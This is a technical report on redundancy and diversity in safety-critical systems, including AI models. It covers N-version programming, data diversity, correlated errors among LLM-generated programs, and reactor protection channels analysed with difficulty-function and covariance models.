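# Input-data diversity as a criterion for redundant AI versions in safety-critical systems

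## Why redundant AI versions can fail together

Redundancy means giving one task to several components so that the system keeps working when one fails. Engineers have long relied on it in aircraft, railway signalling and nuclear plants, and developers now apply it to AI models whose errors could injure people. A self-driving car, for example, may run two or three image-recognition models side by side, each of which reports whether the traffic light ahead is red. Each model is a *version*, meaning one of several models or programs that do the same task in one system. The extra versions are worth adding only if they err on different occasions. A *joint failure* occurs when two or more versions are wrong about the same light. If all of them are wrong, no rule for combining their answers can recover the right one.

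One proposed remedy is input-data diversity, in which the versions work from different data, such as images from two cameras instead of one. How much this can help depends on how the system combines the versions' answers and on simple probability.

### Pairs, votes and independence

Suppose the car brakes whenever at least one of two models reports red. It then runs a red light only if both models miss it. Bishop explains in *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) that industrial shutdown systems often use such a pair and take the safe action whenever the two disagree. The drawback is false alarms, since either model alone can stop the car at a green light, which is dangerous on a fast road.

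With three models the car can follow the majority. One wrong model then does no harm, whether it misses a real red light or reports a false one, but two wrong models defeat the vote. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, worked out what such a vote is worth for computer hardware. Let each version be right with probability R, and assume *failure independence*: one version's failure does not change the probability that another fails. The vote is right if all three versions are right, which has probability R³, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways, each with probability R²(1 − R). The sum is

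R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³.

For R = 0.99 this gives 0.9997, so a single model misreads one light in 100 and the vote misreads about three in 10,000. Under the same assumption, the braking pair misses one red light in 10,000. Below R = 0.5 the vote is less reliable than a single version, which is why Lyons and Vanderkulk recommended redundancy only for components that are already reliable. Their formula also requires a voting circuit that never fails.

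The low error rate depends mostly on the assumption that the models fail independently. If a tenth of each model's errors fall on images that all three get wrong, the vote is wrong on at least one image in 1,000, more than three times the rate the formula gives. Adding a fourth and fifth model that fail on the same images would not bring the rate below one in 1,000.

Identical copies are the extreme case. Suppose three computers run the same trained network on the same camera frame, in which low sun has washed out the red lamp. All three perform the same arithmetic on the same pixels, so if one reports green, they all do. The vote is unanimous, but its reliability is still 0.99, the same as that of a single copy. The copies do guard against a burnt-out processor, the kind of failure Lyons and Vanderkulk had in mind, because that affects one machine at a time. But an error that the network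 acquired in training is in every copy. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) states that copying a software component copies its design faults, and that copies that meet the same demands fail together. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) makes the same point about AI models.

Whether redundant versions receive the same demands matters, because even identical copies can back each other up if their inputs differ. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely coupled machines. This setup tolerated 82 per cent of software failures, because many of them arose only in particular internal states, which the two machines did not reach in the same way.

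### The experiment of 1986

The classic defence against design faults was different code. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed *N-version programming* in 1977. Separate teams write N programs from one specification without talking to each other, the system runs all of them on every input, and a decision rule such as a majority vote selects the output. Avizienis's "fundamental conjecture" was that separate teams would seldom produce similar errors at the same point. Some practitioners went further and calculated reliability as though the failures were statistically independent.

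John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, published a test of that stronger assumption in 1986. Their later *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes the design. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for software that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 test inputs. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million inputs, drawn to resemble real use. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. Even so, programs failed on the same inputs so often that Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99 per cent confidence level.

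By a rough estimate from their figures, majority votes among three of the programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million on average. The formula for independent failures gives fewer than two in a million at the same average failure rate, so the votes failed more than twenty times as often as it predicts. Voting was still much more reliable than using a single program.

Avizienis and several of his former students blamed the result on student programmers, a casual development process and thin testing. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where the critics had published failure rates. They added that a NASA-led group had also rejected independence, using 20 programs from a more closely managed project. According to Bishop, the average trio in the NASA experiment still failed a quarter as often as a single program. Bishop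 has a better objection to the missile task, whose specification is full of "or" operations. These hide an internal error unless all the other conditions are false, so unrelated errors in different programs tend to surface on the same inputs. He estimates that this could multiply joint failures by ten or a hundred. The size of the 1986 effect may therefore be peculiar to the task, but the effect itself is harder to dismiss, because the NASA programs offered little scope for such masking and still did not fail independently.

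Many of the faults behind the joint failures of 1986 lay in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs. A theory that Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published in 1985 shows how that can happen. If some inputs are harder than others for everyone, failures coincide even when the teams have had no contact. Suppose two models read traffic lights from the same camera, and glare spoils one image in 100. Each model has a 50% chance of misreading a spoiled image, whether or not the other misreads it, and neither makes any other errors. Each model is then wrong on one image in 200. If their failures were independent across all images, both would fail on one image in 40,000. They actually both fail on one in 400, because both misread a quarter of the spoiled images. Adding the second model therefore only halves the risk of missing a red light. In this idealised case, a second camera that the glare does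 not reach would remove that risk.

Diverse versions can even fail together less often than independent versions would. When Bishop and his colleagues switched individual faults on and off in programs for a reactor protection system, some pairs of faults coincided far more often than chance would predict, and others far less. In the most favourable pairs, one program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's only a wrong 0, so the two could never be wrong together.

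### Versions from language models

Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, and several groups are again studying whether such versions fail independently. In July 2026 Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and compared the rest in pairs. Two programs that fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests would be expected to share F₁F₂/T failures if they failed independently. On ordinary tests, about 66 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than that. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, about 72 per cent did.

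Voting raised average reliability slightly, from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. These gains were 43% and 44% of what independent failures would have produced. When all the programs came from the same model, the figures were only 27% and 24%. No combination beat the best single model, which scored 0.98. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest frontier models, so the exact percentages may differ for those. On the other hand, contest problems have precise specifications and one correct behaviour, which removes a common cause of shared mistakes.

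Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs written by coding agents, which are language models equipped with tools for writing and running software. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Majority voting among three programs cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst trio on 419. Voting removed the isolated errors but not the shared ones. In the most common shared error, programs drew a circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle enclosing them.

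Models that answer questions directly show the same weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on one collection of test results and 60 per cent on another, roughly double the baseline or more. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often than weaker ones, so improving accuracy will not solve the problem by itself. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. Majority voting cannot distinguish a widely shared error from agreement on the right answer, and the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

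### Where versions can differ

Littlewood and colleagues distinguish three kinds of differences: in how people build the versions, between the finished versions, and in when the versions fail. Only the third kind protects the passenger. Designers cannot set it directly, so they vary something else and hope that this makes the versions fail at different times.

| What differs | Example at the red light | What the versions still share |
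|---|---|---|
| Code (*code diversity*) | Two teams write separate programs from one specification | The specification and the camera image |
| Architecture (one form of *model diversity*) | Two networks of different design learn from the same photographs | The training photographs and the camera image |
| Training data (*training-data diversity*) | Two networks of the same design learn from photographs of different cities | The design and the camera image |
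| Sensed input (*input diversity*) | One network processes images from two cameras | The trained network and the scene |
| Altered copies of one input (also *input diversity*) | One network processes an image and a slightly brightened copy | The trained network and the original image |

The older literature calls code diversity "design diversity". Designers can also combine the rows. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, for instance, Nagao and Machida (2026) assemble systems from different models or from the images of different cameras on one vehicle.

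Inputs from separate sensors may still be very similar. Two cameras a metre apart record nearly the same scene, and the same low sun may blind both. With *functional diversity*, the versions use different measured quantities. For example, an aircraft can carry instruments that estimate its altitude by different physical principles, and a car could compare its camera image with a radio message from the traffic light. Versions can also receive altered copies of the same input, which requires no extra sensor. This approach relies on *re-expression*, a change to the input that should leave the correct answer the same or change it predictably. *Data Diversity*, by Ammann and Knight, proposed it for conventional software. However, brightening an image cannot restore a lamp that the camera never recorded.

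Strictly, "input-data diversity" refers to differences in the data that versions receive while operating, like the camera images in Nagao and Machida's systems. More loosely, it can also refer to differences in the data they learned from, and the survey *Diversity in Machine Learning* (2018) uses the similar term "data diversification" for training data. This report uses *input diversity* for differences in operating data and *training-data diversity* for differences between training sets. Two networks with different training can still fail together if they receive the same washed-out frame, and feeding one network from two cameras doesn't make up for what that network failed to learn.

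### Rare and out-of-distribution inputs

A *rare input* seldom occurs in operation, while an *out-of-distribution input* is unlike the data in a model's training set, however often it occurs. A red light behind heavy hail may be rare but still similar to the training data of a model whose developers collected thousands of hail photographs. A horizontal traffic light is out of distribution for a model trained only on vertical ones, even in a city where every junction has horizontal lights.

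Rare inputs are a problem mainly because testing provides little evidence about them. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99 per cent confidence in a failure rate no worse than one in 1,000 requires about 4,600 consecutive demands without a failure, and that one in 10,000 requires about 46,000. A situation that arises once in a million images will probably not appear in such a test, so testers will not learn whether the versions fail together on it.

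A few days of driving would reveal the problem with horizontal traffic lights. Every version trained on the same photographs has the same gap, and a second camera is unlikely to help much, since both images show the same unfamiliar row of lamps. A version trained with photographs from a city that has horizontal lights has a better chance of recognizing them.

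## One program run on altered inputs: the data diversity proposal of 1986

Writing several programs for one task is expensive, and the missile experiment showed that they may still fail together. In the same year, 1986, Knight and his colleague Paul Ammann proposed keeping a single program and varying its input instead, a method they called *data diversity*.

The first observation behind the proposal was that a faulty program often fails only in special cases. A tester may try values very close to those that cause a failure and never see one. This makes such faults hard to find, but it also means an input on which the program fails may have many close neighbours on which it works. The second observation was that many inputs have equivalent forms. If a thermometer is accurate to half a degree, a reading of 20.3 degrees is as good as one of 20.1, and a program that crashes on the first may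 handle the second correctly.

Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, a progress report to NASA that includes an early version of the data diversity paper, cites two precedents for data diversity. Jim Gray of Tandem had noticed that some failures did not recur when the system processed the same inputs again, because events happened to occur in a different order. Shepherd, Martin and Morris had proposed giving two versions of a program readings from successive moments, in the hope that the two would not fail at once. Ammann and Knight wanted to change a program's circumstances deliberately rather than rely on chance or the passage of time.

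### Re-expression

Re-expression is the deliberate change to the input. Some re-expressions are approximate, like moving a sensor reading slightly within its tolerance. Others are exact and lose no information. For example, if a program uses only the relative positions of points on a map, the system can rotate the map or move its origin. If the program's answer is a position, the system then has to undo the rotation or shift in that answer.

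An exact re-expression can also split the input into parts. Suppose a program that computes sines fails at 30°. The system can avoid that input by running the program on 10°, 20°, 70° and 80° and combining the four results into the sine of 30°. This works because sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b, and the cosine of an angle is the sine of 90° minus that angle.

Approximate re-expression has a narrower range of uses. *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (2015) states that the function must not be chaotic, meaning that slightly different inputs must not produce very different outputs. The survey gives real-time control programs as the typical application, since they can take a second sensor reading or slightly alter the first. The method is harder to apply to yes-or-no decisions. If an alarm should sound at 100 degrees and the reading is 99.9, adding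 0.2 changes the correct answer. A correct answer for the altered input may then be wrong for the original, so the designer must keep the shift within what the application tolerates.

### Retry blocks and N-copy programming

Ammann and Knight described two ways to use re-expressed inputs. One, the *retry block*, first runs the program on the original input and checks the output with an acceptance test. For a program that sorts a list, the test could check that the result is in order and contains the same items. If the output passes, the system uses it. If not, the system re-expresses the input, runs the same program again and repeats the test until an output passes. If time runs out first, a backup takes over.

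In *N-copy programming*, N copies of the program run in parallel, each on its own re-expressed input, and a voter picks the majority output. This is N-version programming with copies in place of separately written programs. N-copy programming needs no acceptance test, but voting becomes harder. Three copies that receive slightly different temperatures may calculate three slightly different valve settings, all acceptable. The voter therefore needs a rule for how close two outputs must be to count as agreement.

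Both arrangements cost much less than code diversity because developers write and maintain only one program, but the system still incurs the cost of running it several times.

### Narrow and broad failure regions

Whether re-expressing an input helps depends on the shape of the *failure region*, Ammann and Knight's term for a region of the input space in which the program fails. In the simplest case, the input is a single number. Suppose the program fails everywhere in an interval 0.01 wide, and the system re-expresses a failing input by adding a random amount between −0.05 and +0.05, with all amounts equally likely. The new input can land anywhere in an interval 0.1 wide, and the failure region takes up a tenth of it, so the program fails again 10 per cent of the time.

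If the failure region is instead 1 wide and the shift is the same, a failing input more than 0.05 from both edges cannot escape, and 90 per cent of the region is that far inside. An input at an edge escapes half the time, and the chance falls linearly to zero at a depth of 0.05, so inputs in the two edge strips escape a quarter of the time on average. Those strips make up a tenth of the region, so only 2.5 per cent of failing inputs escape.

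More retries widen the gap between the narrow and broad regions. If the program fails on the original input with probability p, and a re-expressed input then fails with probability q, a retry block with n retries fails with probability p × qⁿ, provided that the acceptance test is perfect. In the narrow region q is 0.1 everywhere, so after three retries one in 1,000 of the original failures remains. In the broad region q varies with depth, so qⁿ must be averaged over all failing inputs. That average is still about 95 per cent after three retries and can never fall below 90 per cent, because the inputs deep inside the region fail every time. Only a larger shift could move those inputs out of the region. A shift of up to 5 either way would reduce the share still failing after one retry to 10 per cent, but few applications could accept so large an error in their input.

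N-copy programming has the same weakness. One example is a program with yes-or-no output, inputs spread evenly along the line and three copies with separate random shifts. With the narrow region, the majority is wrong about 27 per cent as often as the single program. With the broad region, it is wrong exactly as often, because the errors that the vote corrects just inside the edges are balanced by those it introduces just outside.

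### The pilot study

Ammann and Knight tested the retry block on seven known faults in the missile programs. Part of each program's input is a list of radar points, whose two coordinates range from −40 to 40. Ammann and Knight re-expressed an input by moving every point to a random place on a small circle around its original position, assuming that radar data have limited precision. For each fault, they took inputs known to cause failure, re-expressed each one 50 times to estimate q, and calculated how much a retry block would reduce the failures. The table gives the share of failures that would remain, as listed in Knight's report.

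| Fault | One retry, circle radius 0.001 | One retry, radius 0.01 | One retry, radius 0.1 | Three retries, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1, 6.3, 8.1 and 8.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 7.1 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 9.1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| 6.2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

For four of the faults, one retry with the smallest shift was enough. Almost nothing worked on fault 6.2, where 0.87 of the failures remained after one retry and 0.75 after three. If every failing input had had the same 0.87 chance of failing again, three retries would have left 0.66 (0.87³). The higher figure suggests that some inputs lay deep inside the failure region.

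Ammann and Knight also mapped slices of two failure regions by varying two coordinates over a fine grid and holding the rest of the input fixed. Both regions were solid, with no points inside where the program worked. The slice for fault 6.2 had roughly 40 billion times the area of the slice for fault 6.3. Grid points 0.2 apart were close enough to trace the larger slice, but the smaller one required a spacing of 0.000001. This agrees with the line example, since the retry block removed fault 6.3 and mostly failed on fault 6.2. Two slices through spaces of 18 and 30 dimensions are weak evidence about failure regions in general, and all seven faults came from programs for a single task.

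The figures in the table are also best cases, because the calculation assumes an acceptance test that catches every wrong output and passes every right one. Checking a sorted list is easy, but checking a decision to launch a missile could require a second program that makes the decision correctly, which would make the first program unnecessary. Ammann and Knight acknowledged that finding a suitable test is a well-known problem for this kind of design. Their 1988 journal paper added a model and some results for N-copy programming, which avoids this problem.

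They also suggested combining the two kinds of diversity, for instance in an N-version system in which each version is a set of copies run on different inputs. Knight's report gives a reason to expect some benefit from this. When researchers traced the joint failures in the missile experiment to individual faults, they rarely found two that caused failure on exactly the same inputs. The failure regions usually overlapped only in part. A shift could therefore move an input out of one program's failure region even if it stayed inside the other's. How best to combine the methods remained an open question.

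### Detecting errors by comparison

A system can also use re-expression only to detect errors. It runs the program on several related inputs and looks for differences between the outputs that the re-expression does not explain. This requires neither an acceptance test nor a majority, and it is useful in testing, where the correct answer is often hard to determine. Ammann (1992), in *Data Redundancy for the Detection and Tolerance of Software Faults*, recommended data redundancy for both testing and operation, though he noted that it raises new issues.

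Knight, Ammann and Santos (1991), in *The Effectiveness of Data Diversity As An Error Detection*, tested this on several commercial programs. They inserted faults into the programs, ran them on re-expressed inputs and compared the outputs. They concluded that data diversity can detect errors effectively. Using commercial programs makes the result less dependent on the missile task, but inserted faults may be easier or harder to expose than the ones programmers leave behind. Detection also depends on the size of the failure region. In the line example, one shifted copy would expose 90 per cent of failures in the narrow region and 2.5 per cent in the broad one. The other failures would go undetected because both runs would give the same wrong answer.

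Comparing results from different inputs is older than electronic computers. In *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues trace it to the British *Nautical Almanac* of 1767. The Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, had one person calculate the moon's noon position for each day of the month and another calculate its midnight position. A third person merged the two lists and checked them.

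### One value with two meanings

In that June 2008 paper, Nguyen-Tuong, Knight and colleagues adapted data diversity to defend against attackers. Accidental failures occur when an input happens to trigger a fault, but an attacker looks for such inputs on purpose, so a method that only makes failure less likely gives weaker protection against attacks. Their system runs two variants of a program and sends every outside input to both unchanged, but each variant stores its own trusted data differently. A monitor compares the variants' behaviour and treats any divergence as an attack.

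Their example is the user ID, the number a Unix-type operating system uses to decide what a program may do. The administrator, who may do anything, has the number 0. The first variant stores user IDs as they are. The second flips 31 of the 32 binary digits in each one, so the administrator's 0 becomes 2,147,483,647. Whenever the variants pass a user ID to the operating system, the system first undoes each variant's encoding and checks that the two results match.

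Suppose an attacker finds a flaw that lets him overwrite the stored ID and writes 0. In the first variant this means the administrator. In the second, 0 decodes to 2,147,483,647, the results don't match, and the monitor raises an alarm. To go unnoticed he would have to write 0 into one variant and 2,147,483,647 into the other, but both receive the same input. Other values fare no better, since flipping digits always changes a number. In the paper's notation, R₀ and R₁ are the two encodings, R₀⁻¹ and R₁⁻¹ are the decodings, and the requirement is

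R₀⁻¹(x) ≠ R₁⁻¹(x) for every x.

The original method could not offer such a guarantee because nobody knows in advance where a program's failure regions lie. A random shift will probably move an input out of a small region but probably not out of a large one. Here the designers first choose a class of attack, those that insert a complete false user or group ID, and then choose encodings under which no value can have the same meaning in both variants. The guarantee holds whichever flaw the attacker exploits, even if he knows both encodings. By contrast, defences that randomise a program's memory layout depend on a secret that attackers have sometimes guessed.

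The guarantee holds only if both variants process outside input identically before it reaches the protected data, and if the attack replaces the whole value. The encoding leaves the top bit unchanged because the operating system gives negative IDs a special meaning, so an attack that changed only that bit would succeed. Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues considered such an attack unlikely because the most precise known remote attacks of this kind overwrite eight bits at a time.

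Applying the method to the Apache web server took 73 manual changes to its source code. With a single client computer sending requests, the modified server delivered 13 per cent less data per second than the unmodified program. Under full load it delivered 58 per cent less, mainly because it did all its computing twice. When the two variants disagree, the monitor can only raise an alarm, because it has no majority to show which user ID is genuine. It also cannot detect a mistake that both variants make, such as applying a faulty rule that gives an ordinary user access to a private file.

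## Reactor protection channels that read different physical signals

If a blocked pipe makes a pressure gauge read low, expressing its readings in another form will not correct them. Nuclear engineers therefore base redundant shutdown decisions on different measurements.

A reactor can have two protection channels, each with its own sensors and computer. One computer triggers a shutdown when the pressure readings become dangerous, and the other does the same for temperature. Either channel can shut the reactor down on its own. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002) analyse a system of this kind in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*. They call a situation that requires a shutdown a *demand*. The system misses a demand only if both channels miss it.

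This arrangement is an example of functional diversity. US nuclear guidance instead calls the use of different measured quantities *signal diversity*. It reserves "functional diversity" for different physical actions, such as inserting control rods and injecting boron, either of which can stop the chain reaction.

### The US criteria

Engineers could usually assume that older, analogue protection equipment would fail together only through slow processes such as corrosion. They can't assume this of computers, because a software error is present in every copy from the first day. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994) sets out a way to find such weaknesses for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors. The method distinguishes six kinds of diversity and ranks the ways of achieving each. Two are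 human diversity, such as using different companies or engineers, and design diversity, such as pairing analogue with digital equipment. The table shows the other four.

| Kind of diversity | Strongest form | Weaker forms, in descending order |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Different quantities, sensed through different physical effects | Different quantities, sensed through the same effect; the same quantity, sensed by another set of similar sensors |
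| Functional | Different physical mechanisms, such as control rods and boron | Different purpose, control logic or means of actuation; different response times |
| Software | Different algorithms, logic and program structure | Different timing or order of execution; different operating systems; different programming languages |
| Equipment | Different manufacturers with fundamentally different designs | One manufacturer with different designs; different manufacturers with one design; different versions of one design |

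Pressure and neutron flux would be a strong pair of signals. Pressure and water level are a weaker pair if differential-pressure sensors measure both, because one physical disturbance could then distort both readings. Two cameras of the same type would be among the weakest pairs.

To apply the criteria, analysts divide the protection system into blocks, such as computers, whose internal failures should not spread to other blocks. They compare the blocks and decide which are similar enough to be treated as identical. They then assume that all identical blocks fail at once, with the most harmful credible outputs, and calculate how the plant would respond to each accident in its safety analysis. If the result exceeds the limits on radiation or on damage to the reactor's protective barriers, the designers must correct the weakness or justify leaving it.

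Different signals do not always make two channels diverse enough. If one developer supplies both channels on similar computers, Preckshot expects the channels to need different software as well as different signals or functions. By that standard, two channels running the same program would not be diverse enough, even if one read pressure and the other temperature.

Preckshot does, however, rely specifically on signal diversity against one danger. The sensors meant to reveal an accident may give misleading readings because the accident changes how an instrument behaves or because events unfold in an unforeseen order. Two excellent and entirely different programs would both go wrong if given the same false pressure reading. Since such failures are unpredictable by definition, Preckshot recommends another way to detect the event.

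Reactor operators found the method hard to apply because it did not specify which combinations of diversity were sufficient. The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010), written by researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, addressed this. It examined four other industries and nine nuclear plants outside the United States, and proposed three acceptable combinations: analogue with digital equipment, two digital technologies, or different microprocessors. All three also require signal diversity, which was already traditional in reactors.

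The Oak Ridge researchers give two reasons for expecting different signals to help. If the designers have misunderstood how pressure behaves in some accident, a temperature limit may still catch the accident. Different inputs also take the two computers through different sequences of internal states, so the computers are less likely to trigger a shared software fault at the same moment. But a plant has a limited number of useful measurements, and they are physically related. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody can yet quantify the effect of diversity, and base their recommendations on established practice and expert judgement. The NRC continues to revise its review guidance on the subject, most recently in *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024).

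Preckshot warns against multiplying the failure probabilities of blocks that count as identical. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (1999), in *A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems*, show that diversity alone does not justify multiplying them for diverse channels either. If the pressure and temperature channels each miss one demand in 1,000, an engineer cannot conclude from their diversity alone that the pair misses only one in a million.

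### Harsh conditions and hard inputs

Their argument builds on two models from the 1980s, both of which Littlewood (1996) explains in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*. R. P. Hughes's 1987 model concerns hardware. Suppose an emergency cooling system has two pumps of the same type, either of which is sufficient, and one fails to start. The failure suggests that conditions are harsh for pumps of this type, so the other pump is more likely to fail than it seemed before.

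The theory of Eckhardt and Lee applies the same reasoning to separately written programs, with hard inputs, such as the traffic-light images spoiled by glare, in place of harsh conditions. Their *difficulty function*, θ, gives the probability that a program fails on a particular input if chance selects it from all the programs that teams might have written. If two teams work separately but in the same way, both programs have the same difficulty function. The probability that both fail on an input is then θ², and over all inputs it averages

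E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E means the average over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, and Var is the variance. The first term on the right is the prediction under independence. Since a variance is never negative, such programs can on average do no better than that prediction, and they match it only if every input is equally hard.

In 1989 Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that must use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, since an input that is hard for one method may be easy for the other. The covariance of the two functions, which can be negative, then replaces the variance.

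### The joint failure probability

The 1999 paper extends this reasoning to channels that differ in their inputs as well. A demand is now a pair of values, a pressure p and a temperature t, and f(p, t) is the probability that the next demand has those values. Real channels would read several quantities over time, but the argument is the same. Each channel has its own difficulty function:

- θ_P(p) is the probability that a randomly selected pressure program fails at pressure p.
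- θ_T(t) is the probability that a randomly selected temperature program fails at temperature t.

Littlewood and colleagues then grant the advocates of functional diversity a strong assumption. On any given demand, they suppose, the channels do such different things that the failure of one reveals nothing about the other. The probability that both fail on the demand (p, t) is therefore θ_P(p) × θ_T(t). Averaging over all demands gives

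P(both fail) = Σ f(p, t) θ_P(p) θ_T(t) = E[θ_P θ_T].

The covariance of the two difficulties is the average of (θ_P − E[θ_P]) × (θ_T − E[θ_T]). Multiplying this out gives E[θ_P θ_T] − E[θ_P]E[θ_T], so

P(both fail) = E[θ_P] × E[θ_T] + Cov(θ_P, θ_T).

The product on the right is the two channels' failure rates multiplied together. The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for the pressure channel also tend to be hard for the temperature channel. The probability that both channels fail is then higher than the product, even though they fail independently on each individual demand.

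These are averages over programs that might have been written, but a plant has only the two it installed. Littlewood and colleagues show in their 2001 review that the equation also holds for two finished programs. If a program always behaves the same way on a given demand, its difficulty there is 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. The joint failure probability is then the probability that a demand falls in both programs' error sets, where a program's error set is all the demands on which it fails.

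### A rare kind of demand

Suppose 99 per cent of demands are ordinary, and each channel fails on them with probability 0.001. On the other 1 per cent, perhaps very fast accidents, each channel fails with probability 0.5.

| | Ordinary demands | Rare demands | All demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of demands | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Probability that a given channel fails | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.00599 |
| Probability that both fail | 0.000001 | 0.25 | 0.00250099 |

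Each channel fails on about 0.6 per cent of all demands. If their failures were independent, the probability of both failing on the same demand would be 0.00599², or about 36 in a million. They both fail on about 2,500 demands in a million, or 0.25 per cent, about 70 times as many. The difference between the two probabilities, 0.002465, is the covariance. Adding the second channel reduces the failure rate by a factor of only 2.4.

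In a million demands, the 10,000 rare ones produce 2,500 joint failures and the 990,000 ordinary ones produce about one. Making both channels perfect on ordinary demands would remove about 16 per cent of each channel's failures but almost none of the joint ones. Halving each channel's failure probability on rare demands, from 0.5 to 0.25, would cut joint failures to about a quarter.

An operator who sees the pressure channel fail can reason as in the pump example. About 83 per cent of that channel's failures occur on rare demands, so this demand is probably one of them. The chance that the temperature channel has failed too is therefore about 42 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent before the operator saw the failure. Engineers of redundant hardware use a similar quantity called the *beta factor*, which is the probability that a failure in one channel comes with failures in the others from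 a common cause. Littlewood cites an earlier study that found some data to support values between 0.07 and 0.4. The example's 42 per cent is just above the top of this range, so it is pessimistic but not unreasonable.

### When the covariance is zero or negative

In the example, each demand is equally difficult for both channels. For a given spread of difficulty in each channel, this is the worst case, and designers use different signals to avoid it.

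Suppose instead that a different 1 per cent of demands is hard for each channel. Very fast accidents might be hard for the pressure channel, and very slow ones for the temperature channel. Each channel still fails on 0.6 per cent of demands. But because each is reliable on the demands that are hard for the other, the covariance is negative, and both fail on only 11 demands in a million, less than a third of what independence predicts.

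A small overlap is enough to reverse this. If a tenth of the demands that are hard for one channel are also hard for the other, both fail on about 260 demands in a million. That is almost ten times fewer than with complete overlap, but still seven times as many as the product of the failure rates would predict. An engineer who rightly chooses different signals could therefore still badly misjudge the reliability they provide.

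The covariance is exactly zero if all demands are equally difficult for one channel. Knowing that this channel failed then gives no information about the demand, so the channels fail independently however much the difficulty varies for the other. The covariance is also zero if pressure and temperature are statistically independent across demands, which is unrealistic because both describe the state of the same reactor. Finally, positive and negative associations between the difficulties could happen to cancel out. Littlewood and colleagues accept that zero covariance is possible but think a positive covariance is much more plausible, and they consider a negative one even harder to justify than independence.

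There is some evidence that the correlation can be negative. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between difficulty functions from two sets of experimental programs and found it positive for the missile programs of 1986 and negative for programs in which Knight and Ammann had planted errors. The 2001 review describes the second case as rather contrived. Establishing the negative correlation also took 13 programs written by one method and 29 by another, which is more than any reactor project will ever have.

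Low overlap between the channels' failures also does not always help a majority vote. Suppose there are three rare kinds of demand, each making up 1 per cent of the total. The pressure channel fails only on kinds 1 and 2, the temperature channel only on 2 and 3, and a neutron-flux channel only on 1 and 3, and each always fails on those kinds. Each channel therefore fails on 2 per cent of demands. Two of the three fail on every rare demand, so the majority is wrong 3 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for three copies of one channel. If any single channel could order the shutdown, the same three would never miss a demand. Littlewood and colleagues note in their review that diversity can make majority voting less reliable in this way. When either of two channels is sufficient, different methods with the same average reliability do at least as well on average as one method used twice.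 Even then, a much less reliable second method can cancel the benefit of diversity.

### Recommending diversity without assuming independence

Littlewood and his co-authors still consider functional diversity good practice and a likely way to achieve high reliability. Different inputs lead the design teams to different solutions, which may contain different faults. Different sensors and wiring also reduce the chance that one physical fault disables both channels. Littlewood and his co-authors object only to treating these advantages as proof of independence. Reducing joint failures of the sensors, for example, does not show that the programs that read them have unrelated faults.

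Even their assumption of independence on each individual demand may be too optimistic. If the project managers sent both teams the same mistaken correction to the requirements, the teams could make related errors that separate work would not have produced. The covariance formula would then leave out part of the dependence.

The assessor therefore has to find out how often the channels fail together, which Littlewood and colleagues judge to be about as hard as measuring the whole system's reliability from scratch. Some industries instead limit how much reliability a designer may claim for redundancy. In their 2002 paper, Littlewood and colleagues describe such limits as rules of thumb that may lack a solid scientific basis.

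Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, found a better-supported limit for one kind of reactor protection system. The system had two channels, only one of which contained software, and responded to fewer than 20 types of demand. The plant's safety case already included estimates of how often the hardware would fail on each type, but only an overall failure rate was available for the software. Bishop and his colleagues therefore assumed the worst case, in which the software's failures are concentrated on the types of demand for which the other channel is weakest.

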